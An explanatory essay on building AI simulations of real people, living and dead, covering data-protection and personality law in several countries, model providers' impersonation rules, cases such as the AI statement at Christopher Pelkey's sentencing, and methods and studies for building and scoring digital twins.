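The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader in that it covers any information about an identifiable living person, including their opinions and the messages they wrote. A company that simulates a living European from text alone therefore needs a lawful basis for using the material, and usually explicit consent where the messages reveal the person's health, religion or politics. The target can ask the company to show them the data, correct it or erase it. People acting purely for personal or household purposes are exempt, so the regulation might not apply to a niece who built a simulation on her own computer and kept it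 to herself, but it would apply to a company she hired.

The GDPR does not apply to the dead, but member states can make rules for them. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. France lets people leave directions about their data, and Italy lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's rights unless that person forbade it in writing. In a country without such rules, Peter's political opinions lose GDPR protection when he dies. Joan's personal data is still protected, including his messages about her divorce, so she could demand that a company remove those messages even though she has no standing to object to the simulation itself.

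### China

China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, portrait, reputation or privacy, and it protects the spoken voice by analogy with the portrait. This protection has no fixed term, but it lasts only while close relatives are alive to claim it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, close relatives can inspect, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise before dying. That law exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs. Since 2023, services that edit faces or spoken voices have had to tell users to get separate consent from the person depicted.

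Rules on human-like interactive AI, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality, ways of thinking and communication styles for emotional interaction, whether in text, sound or pictures. They fit a text-only griefbot much better than anything in the American statutes. But they mostly regulate how a provider treats its users, for example by requiring it to tell them that they are talking to AI and to watch for dependence. The first draft, from December 2025, would have banned services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. That would have stopped a company from offering Nora a simulation of Peter, whatever Peter had wanted.

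In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a separate draft on digital humans, covering virtual figures that have a human appearance. It proposed requiring labels for these figures and consent from anyone whose personal information was used to create them.

### A private person in text only

Suppose Nora's simulation of Peter answers in text, with no photograph or sound, and she values it for giving the advice he would have given. In California and New York, he lacks the commercial value the law requires, and a text chat is not a digital replica anyway. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft cover only how a person looks and sounds. France has a criminal offence that mentions a person's words, but it concerns visual or audio content.

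Tennessee's protection of names might help a little, because a company would need consent from Peter's executor or heirs to use his name to sell subscriptions to the simulation. The company could probably avoid this requirement by selling the product as "a husband" without naming Peter, though that might not work once Nora typed in his name herself. The act doesn't address whether the simulation gives the advice Peter would have given.

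Copyright protects some of the material used to build a simulation. The writer of a letter keeps the copyright even though the recipient owns the paper. In 1987 the novelist J. D. Salinger used this rule to stop a biographer from quoting and closely paraphrasing his unpublished letters. Peter's copyright passes to his heirs, so a simulation that repeated long passages from his messages could infringe it. Copyright does not cover opinions or habits of speech, so a simulation that wrote new sentences in Peter's style might copy nothing that copyright protects.

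British law is more relevant because it gives people a right, lasting until twenty years after death, not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The politician Alan Clark relied on it in 1998, when he sued a London newspaper over a column written as his secret diary. The column was a parody and named its real author, but the court found that many readers would think Clark had written it. His claim was about who wrote the words, so he didn't need to show that anyone had copied his face. It is much less certain whether one reply in a private chat counts as a literary work, and a clear notice that a machine wrote it would weaken the claim.

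Defamation law protects the living from damaging falsehoods, including invented quotations, but in the United States and England nobody can sue for defamation of the dead. Ruth could sue if a public simulation had her confess to stealing from the depot, but her niece could not do so on her behalf after her death.

Some of this gap is justified, because heirs who owned a dead person's opinions could suppress any account they disliked. Biographers and historians constantly say what dead people thought, and Hilary Mantel wrote three novels from Thomas Cromwell's point of view. But a novel's readers know who imagined the character's thoughts, whereas a simulation answers in the first person, on demand, about matters the real person may never have considered. A narrower rule than ownership could require anyone who publishes new statements in a real person's name to say who composed them and on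 what evidence, while leaving everyone free to write about the dead.

### The model providers' rules

A builder who uses a commercial base model must also follow its provider's terms. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits undisclosed impersonation of anyone, living or dead, that is meant to deceive. OpenAI's rules of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic prohibits using its models to convince people they are talking with a human when they are not. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids impersonating another individual "without consent, authorization, or legal right".

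Nora's private chat would seem to pass Google's test if it were clearly labelled as a simulation. Meta's wording is harder to apply, because Peter never consented and Nora can hardly claim a legal right to his opinions when the law recognises none. The rules are also contractual, so Joan cannot enforce them. She can report the account and hope the provider acts.

These policies rely heavily on disclosure, while the newer American texts rely on it very little. An actor whose face appears in an unauthorised advertisement has lost control of how it is used, even if every viewer knows the advertisement is fake. The main danger of a text simulation is that someone mistakes its output for the target's own view, and a notice reduces that danger. But if the notice says only that AI produced a reply, readers still have to guess how much of it came from the target.

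### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of him addressed Horcasitas. It began by stating that it was an AI recreation. It later said, "In another life, we probably could have been friends," and spoke of Pelkey's belief in forgiveness.

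AI supplied Pelkey's face and spoken voice, but his sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, so the statement did not rely on a language model to predict his opinions. She could address the court because Arizona law gives relatives of a homicide victim the right to be heard at sentencing. She based the statement on her knowledge of her brother, his religious faith and what others who knew him had written. This was reasonably good evidence about his character, but it could not establish what he would have said about the shooting to the man being sentenced for it.

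Wales herself had not forgiven Horcasitas, and the family asked for the maximum sentence. This counts in her favour, since she was evidently not using her brother to repeat her own position. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and that the forgiveness in it reflected the man he had heard about. He told the family they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". He then imposed the maximum of ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution requested.

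Horcasitas appealed, and his lawyer, Jason Lamm, said a higher court might consider whether the judge had relied improperly on the video. Maura Grossman, who studies AI and law at the University of Waterloo, saw no major problem, because the video was not trial evidence and was shown to a judge, not a jury. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, said of AI in general that it could hinder justice if people used it inappropriately.

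Lang's phrase "as you saw it" accurately describes the statement. Wales could have read the same words aloud and introduced them as what she believed her brother would say. The court would have received the same information and been less likely to treat her belief as his testimony.

### Joaquin Oliver's interview

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. On 4 August 2025, which would have been Oliver's 25th birthday, the former CNN presenter Jim Acosta published an interview with a simulation of Oliver. Oliver's parents had commissioned the simulation and invited Acosta to interview it. When Acosta asked how to address gun violence, the simulation recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. It also talked about basketball and *Star Wars*.

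Here software composed the answers, drawing on what Oliver had written and posted. His parents could speak for the family, but their approval in advance did not mean they wrote each reply. As a boy, Oliver had written a letter asking gun owners why they objected to universal background checks, which is some evidence for the general direction of the first recommendation. The rest of the answer reads like a policy summary that a language model might give to anybody, and nothing in the letter supports attributing it to him.

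Critics found the interview ghoulish and pointed out that Acosta could have spoken to living survivors of school shootings. Manuel Oliver, Joaquin's father, replied that the real problem was the shooting of his son, and that people should not blame Acosta because the idea had been the parents'. He has campaigned against gun violence since the killing, and few people have a stronger claim to draw attention to it in Joaquin's name. The objection about evidence still holds, because viewers heard what Joaquin's parents wanted to tell the country and what a model generated from his records, and could not separate either from Joaquin's own views.

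### Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora

When OpenAI released its video app Sora in the autumn of 2025, living people had to opt in before others could put them in videos. Historical figures had no such protection, and users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. Some showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and said representatives of other public figures could ask for the same.

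Nobody connected to King had authorised the words attributed to him in the videos, and the people who wrote them did not claim to have evidence for them. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but accepted that families should ultimately control the use of a likeness. Its policy still left families to find the videos and complain. King's estate is unusually well placed to do so, having helped establish Georgia's post-mortem right of publicity in a 1982 case against a company that was selling plastic busts of him.

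An estate's permission does not guarantee that a use is faithful to the person. In 2018 the company that licenses Martin Luther King Jr.'s work let Ram Trucks play part of his sermon "The Drum Major Instinct" over a Super Bowl advertisement. The permission was valid and the recording was genuine, but elsewhere in the same sermon King had warned his congregation about advertisers and about people who buy cars they cannot afford. A licence to simulate someone offers even less assurance of faithfulness, because the model produces sentences the person never spoke.

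### Advertising through griefbots

Some businesses have considered advertising through simulations. You, Only Virtual, which builds simulations of the dead, was considering making non-paying users watch an ad before each chat, according to SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and NPR. Its founder, Justin Harrison, was also considering having the simulations insert targeted ads into conversations. Alex Quinn, who runs the parent company of the video service StoryFile, was interested in simulations that would "probe for information" to sell to advertisers. He said several companies were already testing such uses internally.

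An advertisement inside the chat puts words in the dead person's mouth, while one shown before the chat is only irritating. The company would choose the message, the advertiser would pay for it, and only the manner of delivery would come from the dead person. Harrison and Quinn defend the practice on essentially commercial grounds, arguing that someone has to pay for the service. Quinn also wanted the result to seem authentic, since a clumsy pitch might drive customers away. This is worse for the mourner, because a more convincing imitation makes the false recommendation more persuasive.

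Tennessee's act would probably apply to this practice even in text, since it prohibits using a dead person's name to advertise goods without the executor's or heirs' consent. Other states' laws fit private people poorly. A company might argue that an unknown grandmother's identity had no commercial value when she died, even while it sold her recommendations to restaurants. Using the simulation to probe for information raises a different problem, because the data would come from the living mourner. In Europe the GDPR would protect the mourner, and consent to a simulation of Laura would not cover collecting the mourner's data.

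### A licence and a warrant

A licence gives someone permission to use a person's name, face or spoken voice. A warrant, as used here, is the evidence that justifies saying "this is what she thought". Heirs can inherit a licence by will or under a statute. They may also have plenty of evidence from decades of living with the person, but that doesn't come from the inheritance. A close friend with no legal rights could have better evidence than the executor.

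The support for a reply can range from an exact quotation to nothing. Suppose Ruth's niece asks about lending money. If Ruth once texted "never lend what you can't afford to lose", the simulation can quote her and give the date. If she said much the same in several interviews, it can summarise her view. If the records contain only remarks about thrift and family, advice about a particular loan is an inference, and the simulation should present it as one. If she never mentioned the subject, the reply is a guess generated by the base model. Ruth's signed consent authorises the simulation in all four cases, but it doesn't make the guess more likely to match what she would have said.

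The evidence required for what a simulation says should rise with the consequences. A wrong guess about someone's favourite biscuits does little harm in a private chat. A statement to a court, an endorsement in an election or a prediction of what an unconscious patient would want needs much stronger evidence, and a named living person who takes responsibility for it. Builders can store the source passages used for each reply. These show what the model was given, though they cannot prove that its conclusion was right.

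## Collecting the material and building the simulation

A builder can cite evidence for a reply only if the records contain some, and each kind of record covers a different part of a person.

| Material | What it records well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Everyday wording, jokes, quick reactions | Reasons, and anything both people already knew or settled by phone |
| Public writing | Considered opinions and the arguments for them | Doubts, private conduct, and the wording before an editor changed it |
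| Surveys | Answers on many topics in a form that is easy to compare | Voice, reasons, and any opinion missing from the answer options |
| Long interviews | Stories and reasons in the person's own words | Topics nobody raised, and things the person would not tell an interviewer |
| Relatives' descriptions | Childhood, habits, and behaviour that nobody wrote down | The person's own wording, and whatever the relative forgot, never saw or prefers not to mention |

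Private messages usually contain the most voice and the fewest explanations. Ruth might text her niece "told him no", which sounds like her but leaves out what he asked and why she refused. An interviewer can ask about both. Surveys can supply many answers but little voice. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built digital twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, using 949 answers per participant, but hardly any of those answers would help a model write a text message.

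### How readers and relatives shape the record

People change register from one audience to the next, which the linguist Allan Bell called "audience design" in 1984. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that generates posts and messages for simulated users, applies his idea by varying length, emoji, self-censorship and openness with the expected reader. If Ruth swears in texts to her friends at the depot, a simulation built only from those texts might also swear when writing to her niece.

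Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, tried to separate a person's general writing habits from the wording they keep for one correspondent. They used emails from eight employees of the energy company Enron to 35 regular contacts. Giving the model up to three of the author's earlier exchanges, from the same correspondence where possible, cut its error on 20 features of style by nearly half. Removing the list of the author's most common words from the full system raised the error by 6.7 per cent, while swapping the list of words typical of one correspondent for another correspondent's list raised it by only 0.9 per cent.

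This is at most weak evidence that general habits matter more, because neither effect was statistically reliable and the model still had real exchanges with the right person after the swap. Builders should therefore label each passage with its recipient and date, and search the target's correspondence with the current chat partner first.

The people who supply the records also shape them. In *Recreation of EA Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026), Alexey Turchin, who works on digital immortality, describes simulating a friend who died in 2022. The archive held about 4,000 pages, including 2,000 pages of private communications and 1,300 of scientific publications. Kiriluk kept no diaries. His mother contributed memories, recordings and photographs. She also asked for the simulation to have a cat, so it now has a ginger one and writes that it doesn't know where the cat came from. That addition is harmless,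 but a parent could just as easily leave out a quarrel or a love affair, and users would have no way to notice. A builder should store relatives' contributions separately, each labeled with the contributor's name.

### Answers to set aside before building

The builder should choose the held-out test questions before anyone starts writing the prompt. If Ruth's answer to a test question is anywhere in the simulation's material, the simulation can copy it, and a correct reply won't show that it can predict her views. The builder must also keep the answers out of any summary of her records and away from whoever adjusts the prompt.

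People repeat themselves, so removing the answer itself is not enough. Ruth may have told three friends the same story in the same week. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions before setting 183 of the 949 aside. Splitting the records by date also helps. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a Dutch survey panel from answers given before 2023 and tested the simulations on later answers.

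The builder should also put the test questions to the same base model without giving it any information about the target. One model in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study scored 65 to 66 per cent this way, with partial credit for near misses, because most people give the same answer to many of the questions. With all of a participant's material it scored 76 per cent, only about 11 points more.

### A long prompt

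The simplest method, which Barbeau used, is to put a description of the person and samples of their writing in the prompt. A builder who adds instructions should word them carefully, because the model may just repeat the samples. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tells its model to treat a participant's earlier answers as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

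*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) is a practitioner's account of this method. Turchin simulated himself, and ranked facts by how well they predict his behaviour. His age, birthplace and mother tongue rank high, while the name of his literature teacher matters only if somebody asks for it. He recommends putting 100 to 500 core facts in the prompt, along with about 30 general rules for playing the character and a file of chat logs to show his style. Less important memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries, go into a separate file for retrieval. He then questions the simulation, adding facts if it gets one wrong and rules or samples if it sounds wrong.

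He judged the result on four measures:

- **Facts: 70 per cent correct.** He asked standard questions about his kindergarten, school, university, friends and particular years.
- **"Vibe": 20 per cent.** This is how well the simulation captures his style and personality. He suggests measuring it by how often independent testers recognise him, but the figure is his own estimate.
- **"Brilliant insights": near zero.** He asked for an interesting tweet, posted the result, and usually got no response.
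- **"Coarseness": 10 per cent.** He estimated that he had written down about 1,000 pages of memories out of a possible 10,000, a total he based on the length of famous memoirs.

The score for facts is probably too high. Turchin had no held-out questions, and he admits that he knew which general questions to expect and had already written answers to them. Correcting a mistake improves the simulation, but the question that revealed it can no longer be used as a test. The method also requires the target to make corrections, so nobody could use it in full for Kiriluk.

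Turchin's list of failures is more useful than his scores. According to the version of *Sideloading* on the forum LessWrong, the simulation portrayed him as cruder than he is, apparently because of stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. It recited facts like a search engine, and on hard questions it went back to answering as a helpful assistant, using knowledge he did not have. Long prompts were also expensive. In 2024, each answer cost about a dollar with a million-token prompt.

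Summarising the records shortens the prompt but loses detail. One German participant answered "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed, which could also describe someone who had chosen a milder option. When Kinzinger and Hartmann included all the material, raw answers produced more accurate twins than summaries with all three models they tried, but the raw answers were nearly three times as long. Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in one earlier project, while a summary of survey answers did worse than the full record in another.

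### Retrieval from an archive

Retrieval software works in four steps:

1. It splits the archive into passages, such as single exchanges of messages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a user asks something, the software turns the question into a vector *q* and compares it with each passage's vector *h*, usually by cosine similarity, *q* · *h* / (|*q*| |*h*|).
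4. It puts the few passages with the highest scores into the prompt, and the model writes a reply.

The method supplies specific facts and opinions well, but it finds passages that resemble the question, which may not be the ones that matter. Given a question about lending money, it could find Ruth's texts about lending a neighbour her ladder and miss the week she cancelled a holiday to help a friend with the rent. Her values show in many such episodes, few of which mention money or family in general terms.

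Jia and colleagues measured how much retrieval adds to a summary. In one of their tasks, simulations using GPT-5.4 matched 50.7 per cent of people's later answers when given background facts such as age and income, 52.1 per cent with a summary of earlier answers added, and 53.1 per cent when the software also retrieved related answers. People with unusual answers were the hardest to predict, although individual records should matter most for them.

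Retrieval can also return outdated information. Friends told Kiriluk's simulation that one of his articles had already come out. The simulation acknowledged this but kept saying in later conversations that it should finish the article. The system now reads a regularly updated list of facts before it reads the archive.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

To fine-tune a model on Ruth's messages, the builder first makes pairs, each with an incoming message *x* and Ruth's actual reply *y*. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

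−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of her reply. The sum gets smaller as the model gives higher probability to the words she used.

Changing every weight is expensive and can damage the model's general abilities. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of them. As *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains, if *W*₀ is a matrix of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with

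*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Only *A* and *B* change in training, so there are *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers to learn instead of *dk*. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 with *r* = 4, that means 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The builder can store these small matrices as a separate file for each target.

Fine-tuning mainly captures habits that recur throughout the training material, such as sentence length, punctuation and favourite phrases. It also reduces the need for detailed prompts. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers at civic meetings, found that fine-tuned models kept a speaker's identity with simple prompts, while ordinary models needed detailed ones.

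A fact that appears once in ten years of messages may leave little trace in a fine-tuned model's weights, and nobody can look up which message led to a reply. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Accurate* that results also depend on how varied a person's records are. In tasks such as tagging films and writing titles for academic papers, fine-tuning did about as well as retrieval for people whose records centred on a few subjects. It did noticeably worse for people with scattered records, for whom combining the two methods did no better than retrieval alone.

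Turchin avoids fine-tuning because it ties the simulation to one model, companies often don't allow fine-tuning of their best models for a year or two, and each correction requires more training.

### The Individual Turing Test

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether friends could pick out a volunteer's replies. The volunteer donated about ten years of private messages. Cleaning, which included removing repetitive replies such as bare acknowledgements, left 72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations. Removing those replies probably helped training, but it also removed some of the volunteer's voice, since friends may well recognise someone by how they say "ok".

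All five simulations used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. One was fine-tuned with LoRA and had no access to the archive. Two used the unmodified model, one with retrieval and the other with A-Mem, a memory system that stores past exchanges as linked notes. The last two added retrieval and A-Mem, respectively, to the fine-tuned model.

Of the 60 prompts, half were everyday chat and half were questions about opinions and preferences. For each prompt, judges saw the volunteer's own reply mixed with the five generated ones and ranked all six by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. Another five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

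The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any other, and it did significantly better than the best simulation, which combined A-Mem with fine-tuning. Among the simulations, the two that combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or A-Mem did best, followed by fine-tuning alone, then retrieval or A-Mem with the unmodified model. In direct comparisons, retrieval with fine-tuning beat retrieval alone 69 per cent of the time and fine-tuning alone 61 per cent of the time.

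The friends had ranked the replies from A-Mem with the unmodified model near the bottom, but strangers preferred them to the volunteer's own replies. The strangers could judge whether a reply was plausible for someone with that profile, but not whether it sounded like the volunteer. A builder who never knew the target is in much the same position.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, while retrieval and A-Mem helped more with opinions. For example, the volunteer preferred big cities to small ones. The fine-tuned model without an archive replied breezily that both had their appeal, but with A-Mem added, it said small cities were too slow. Specific answers still need checking. When asked about films, the model chose mysteries and science fiction with fine-tuning alone, action and fantasy with retrieval alone, and science fiction with both. The paper doesn't print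 the volunteer's answer, so readers can't tell which was right.

Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the combination of A-Mem and fine-tuning could use, starting with the most recent year. Results improved up to about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers suggest the oldest messages reflect outdated habits. Software scored this part of the study by how much the simulation's wording overlapped with the volunteer's real replies, so it doesn't show that friends would stop noticing improvements after eight years.

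The study covers only one person, whose friends and texting habits may be unusual. The significance tests treat each judgement as independent, although the same seven friends made all of them. The model was small, and much stronger ones are now available, so the gap between the simulations and the volunteer may have narrowed. The ranking of methods could change too, because a stronger model might imitate style well from samples alone. None of the five simulations used a long prompt like Turchin's, which would be an obvious alternative now that some models can read a million tokens at once.

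### A living author and a grandmother

If a novelist with a dozen books, hundreds of essays and interviews, and years of letters agrees to be simulated, fine-tuning is a good way to reproduce her voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by writers from leading creative writing programmes. When the models were prompted with 20 excerpts, readers with the same training as those writers strongly preferred the human imitations. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happened in each, and trained GPT-4o to write the excerpt from the description. The same readers now judged the AI version closer to the author's style about 74 per cent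 of the time. Authors with more published work did not get better imitations, and the median cost was $81 per author. The researchers supplied the content of every passage, so the experiment tested style and not opinions.

To capture her opinions, the builder should add retrieval from her essays, interviews and letters, with a date on every passage. The builder should leave out her novels, because her characters' views may not be her own. Her published books make poor test material because the base model may have been trained on them. Since she is alive, the builder should instead ask her new questions and keep her answers from the simulation until testing is over.

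Simulating a grandmother who left forty letters requires a different approach. At 300 words each, the letters total 12,000 words and fit easily into a modern prompt. Retrieval is unnecessary and would only leave some of them out. Forty letters are also very little to fine-tune on, and the model might learn to repeat incidental habits, such as ending every reply with regards to the neighbours. The builder should put the unabridged letters in the prompt and add the family's memories in a separate section, each attributed by name.

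The builder should first set aside about eight letters, including some to different people if possible. These can test whether the simulation writes like the grandmother, but they probably won't cover enough of her opinions to test those. If she wrote all forty to a daughter abroad, they may be full of cheerful news and never mention money. The builder should therefore have the simulation quote the letters where it can and indicate when they don't cover a subject. This is easier if the simulation speaks about her instead of as her, because "She never mentions it in her letters" sounds natural from a narrator but would be a strange thing for her to say about herself.

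## Scoring answers against the person's own answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest held-out questions to score, because nobody has to judge whether two replies mean the same thing. With a living target, the test has four steps:

1. The builder chooses the held-out questions.
2. The target answers them, then answers them again about two weeks later without looking at the first answers.
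3. The simulation answers the same questions, with the same options, in a fresh chat.
4. The builder compares both the simulation's answers and the target's second answers with the target's first answers.

Let *a*ᵢ be the target's first answer to question *i*, *b*ᵢ the second answer and *s*ᵢ the simulation's answer. With *n* questions,

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ] and retest agreement = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ],

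where 1[ ] equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and later repeats 80 of her answers, while her simulation matches 70 of the first ones. Its accuracy is 70 per cent and her retest agreement is 80 per cent. Researchers often divide accuracy by retest agreement, which here gives 0.875. The division makes allowance for questions on which Ruth herself wavers.

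Retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a simulation can exceed it and score a ratio above 1. If Ruth would say yes to a yes-or-no question on 80 per cent of occasions, two of her own answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A simulation that always says yes matches her with probability 0.80, so its ratio is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

On questions with a numerical scale, many studies give partial credit for near misses. They divide the size of the miss by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If Ruth chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation chooses 6, it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

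### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure with 1,052 American volunteers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the study that Scientific American described. They revised the study in November 2026, replacing the older GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The AI interviews lasted about two hours each and combined scripted questions with follow-ups that the AI generated as it went. The script came from an earlier project, so nobody could have tailored it to the test. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and five games played for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

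Some survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, nearly repeated the interview. The researchers removed 27 of these, leaving 150 questions. Keeping those 27 would have raised the accuracy of the interview-based simulations by three percentage points.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
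| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

The ratio of 0.92 sounds close to perfect, but always giving the commonest answer already earns 0.75 without any information about the individual. A fairer calculation starts from that baseline. If *A* is accuracy, *B* is the baseline and *R* is retest agreement, the simulation closes this share of the gap:

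(*A* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*) = (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 0.67.

The fullest simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a generic guess and the participants' own consistency. Simulations based on the interview alone closed half of it, and those based on demographics a twentieth. The 2024 version's much-quoted figure of 85 per cent was a ratio of the first kind.

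Even two-thirds may be slightly too high. The survey answers in the simulation's prompt came from the same round of the study as the answers it had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the answers from two weeks later, the accuracy of the fullest ones fell from 72.8 to 70.7 per cent, while the accuracy of those using the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 68.5. Some of the extra accuracy from the survey answers may therefore reflect how participants felt, or how they read the answer options, at the time. This is another reason to leave time between collecting the target's material and collecting the test answers.

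Much shorter interviews would have given nearly the same accuracy. Removing a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with bullet points, which removed the participant's way of talking, lowered it to 68.7 per cent, so voice made little difference to the score.

In the games, by contrast, two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire did not make the simulations more accurate. In one game, participants split five dollars with a stranger. In another, they decided how much of four dollars to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among four players. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations using only demographics missed the participants' choices by 0.27 on average, and those using interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When participants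 played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

One likely reason is that people rarely talk about anything like these games. No transcript included a statement of how the participant would play, and a model used to check 200 of them identified a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent. The games also set self-interest against generosity, and how someone resolves that conflict has to be tested separately.

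### Nineteen studies with new questions

Olivier Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, by asking about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins the team built scored 72 per cent on held-out questions, which is 88 per cent of the score people got when their repeat answers were compared with their first ones.

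Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports 164 outcomes from these studies, on topics including algorithms that screen job applicants, sharing misinformation and hidden fees. Many of the studies used material that could not have been in any language model's training data. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all of the participant's earlier answers in the prompt.

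| Basis for the answers | Accuracy, with partial credit | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more clearly, to 0.197, but that is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

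Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate from 1 to 7 how little control they feel they have. One chooses 2 and the other 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Twins with more information might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but correctly show who feels less in control.

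Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. Park and colleagues later checked for the same five in their own simulations.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues' twins | Park and colleagues' fullest simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation: answers stay too close to the base model's | Varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | Agreed with the participant on 73% of questions and with the base model on 64% |
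| Stereotyping: answers fit the person's group better than the person | Were closer to demographics-only twins than to people | Agreed with the participant on 73% and with the demographics-only simulation on 69% |
| Representation bias: some groups get worse simulations | Were less accurate for people with less education or income | Gap by education fell from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 |
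| Ideological biases: answers lean in a consistent direction | Gave answers more trusting of people and more favourable to technology | Showed almost no partisan lean, but still gave more trusting answers than people did |
| Hyper-rationality: answers show too much knowledge or calculation | Answered factual questions almost perfectly | Showed no improvement in the money games |

Hyper-rationality is easy to overlook in a simulation of one person, because a correct answer does not look like a mistake. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins made from the Twin-2K-500 data with several newer models. In one task, the twins estimated how many African countries there are after seeing a number meant to sway the guess. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, for at least 93 per cent of the people they simulated. If Ruth has never known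 how many countries Africa has, her simulation should get the question wrong. In another task, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because it carries a small risk. In the models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of twins refused it.

### Correlation across people and across questions

Researchers use "correlation" for two different calculations. Suppose Ruth and her friends Ann and Colin each rate three statements from 0 to 10, then rate them again two weeks later.

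| | "Save up instead of borrowing" | "Relatives should lend each other money" | "Banks can be trusted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7, then 5 | 7, then 9 | 4, then 4 |
| Ann | 5, then 5 | 5, then 3 | 5, then 7 |
| Colin | 6, then 8 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 1 |
| Item mean, both times | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A simulation could ignore who it is supposed to be and always answer 6, 5 and 4. A correlation across questions compares this list with one person's answers. With Ruth's first answers, 7, 7 and 4, the correlation is 0.87 because Ruth, like the group as a whole, agrees more with saving up than with trusting banks. A correlation across people compares the predictions for a single question with each person's answer to it. On lending, the simulation predicts 5 for everybody, so it cannot distinguish Ruth from Colin, and no correlation can be calculated.

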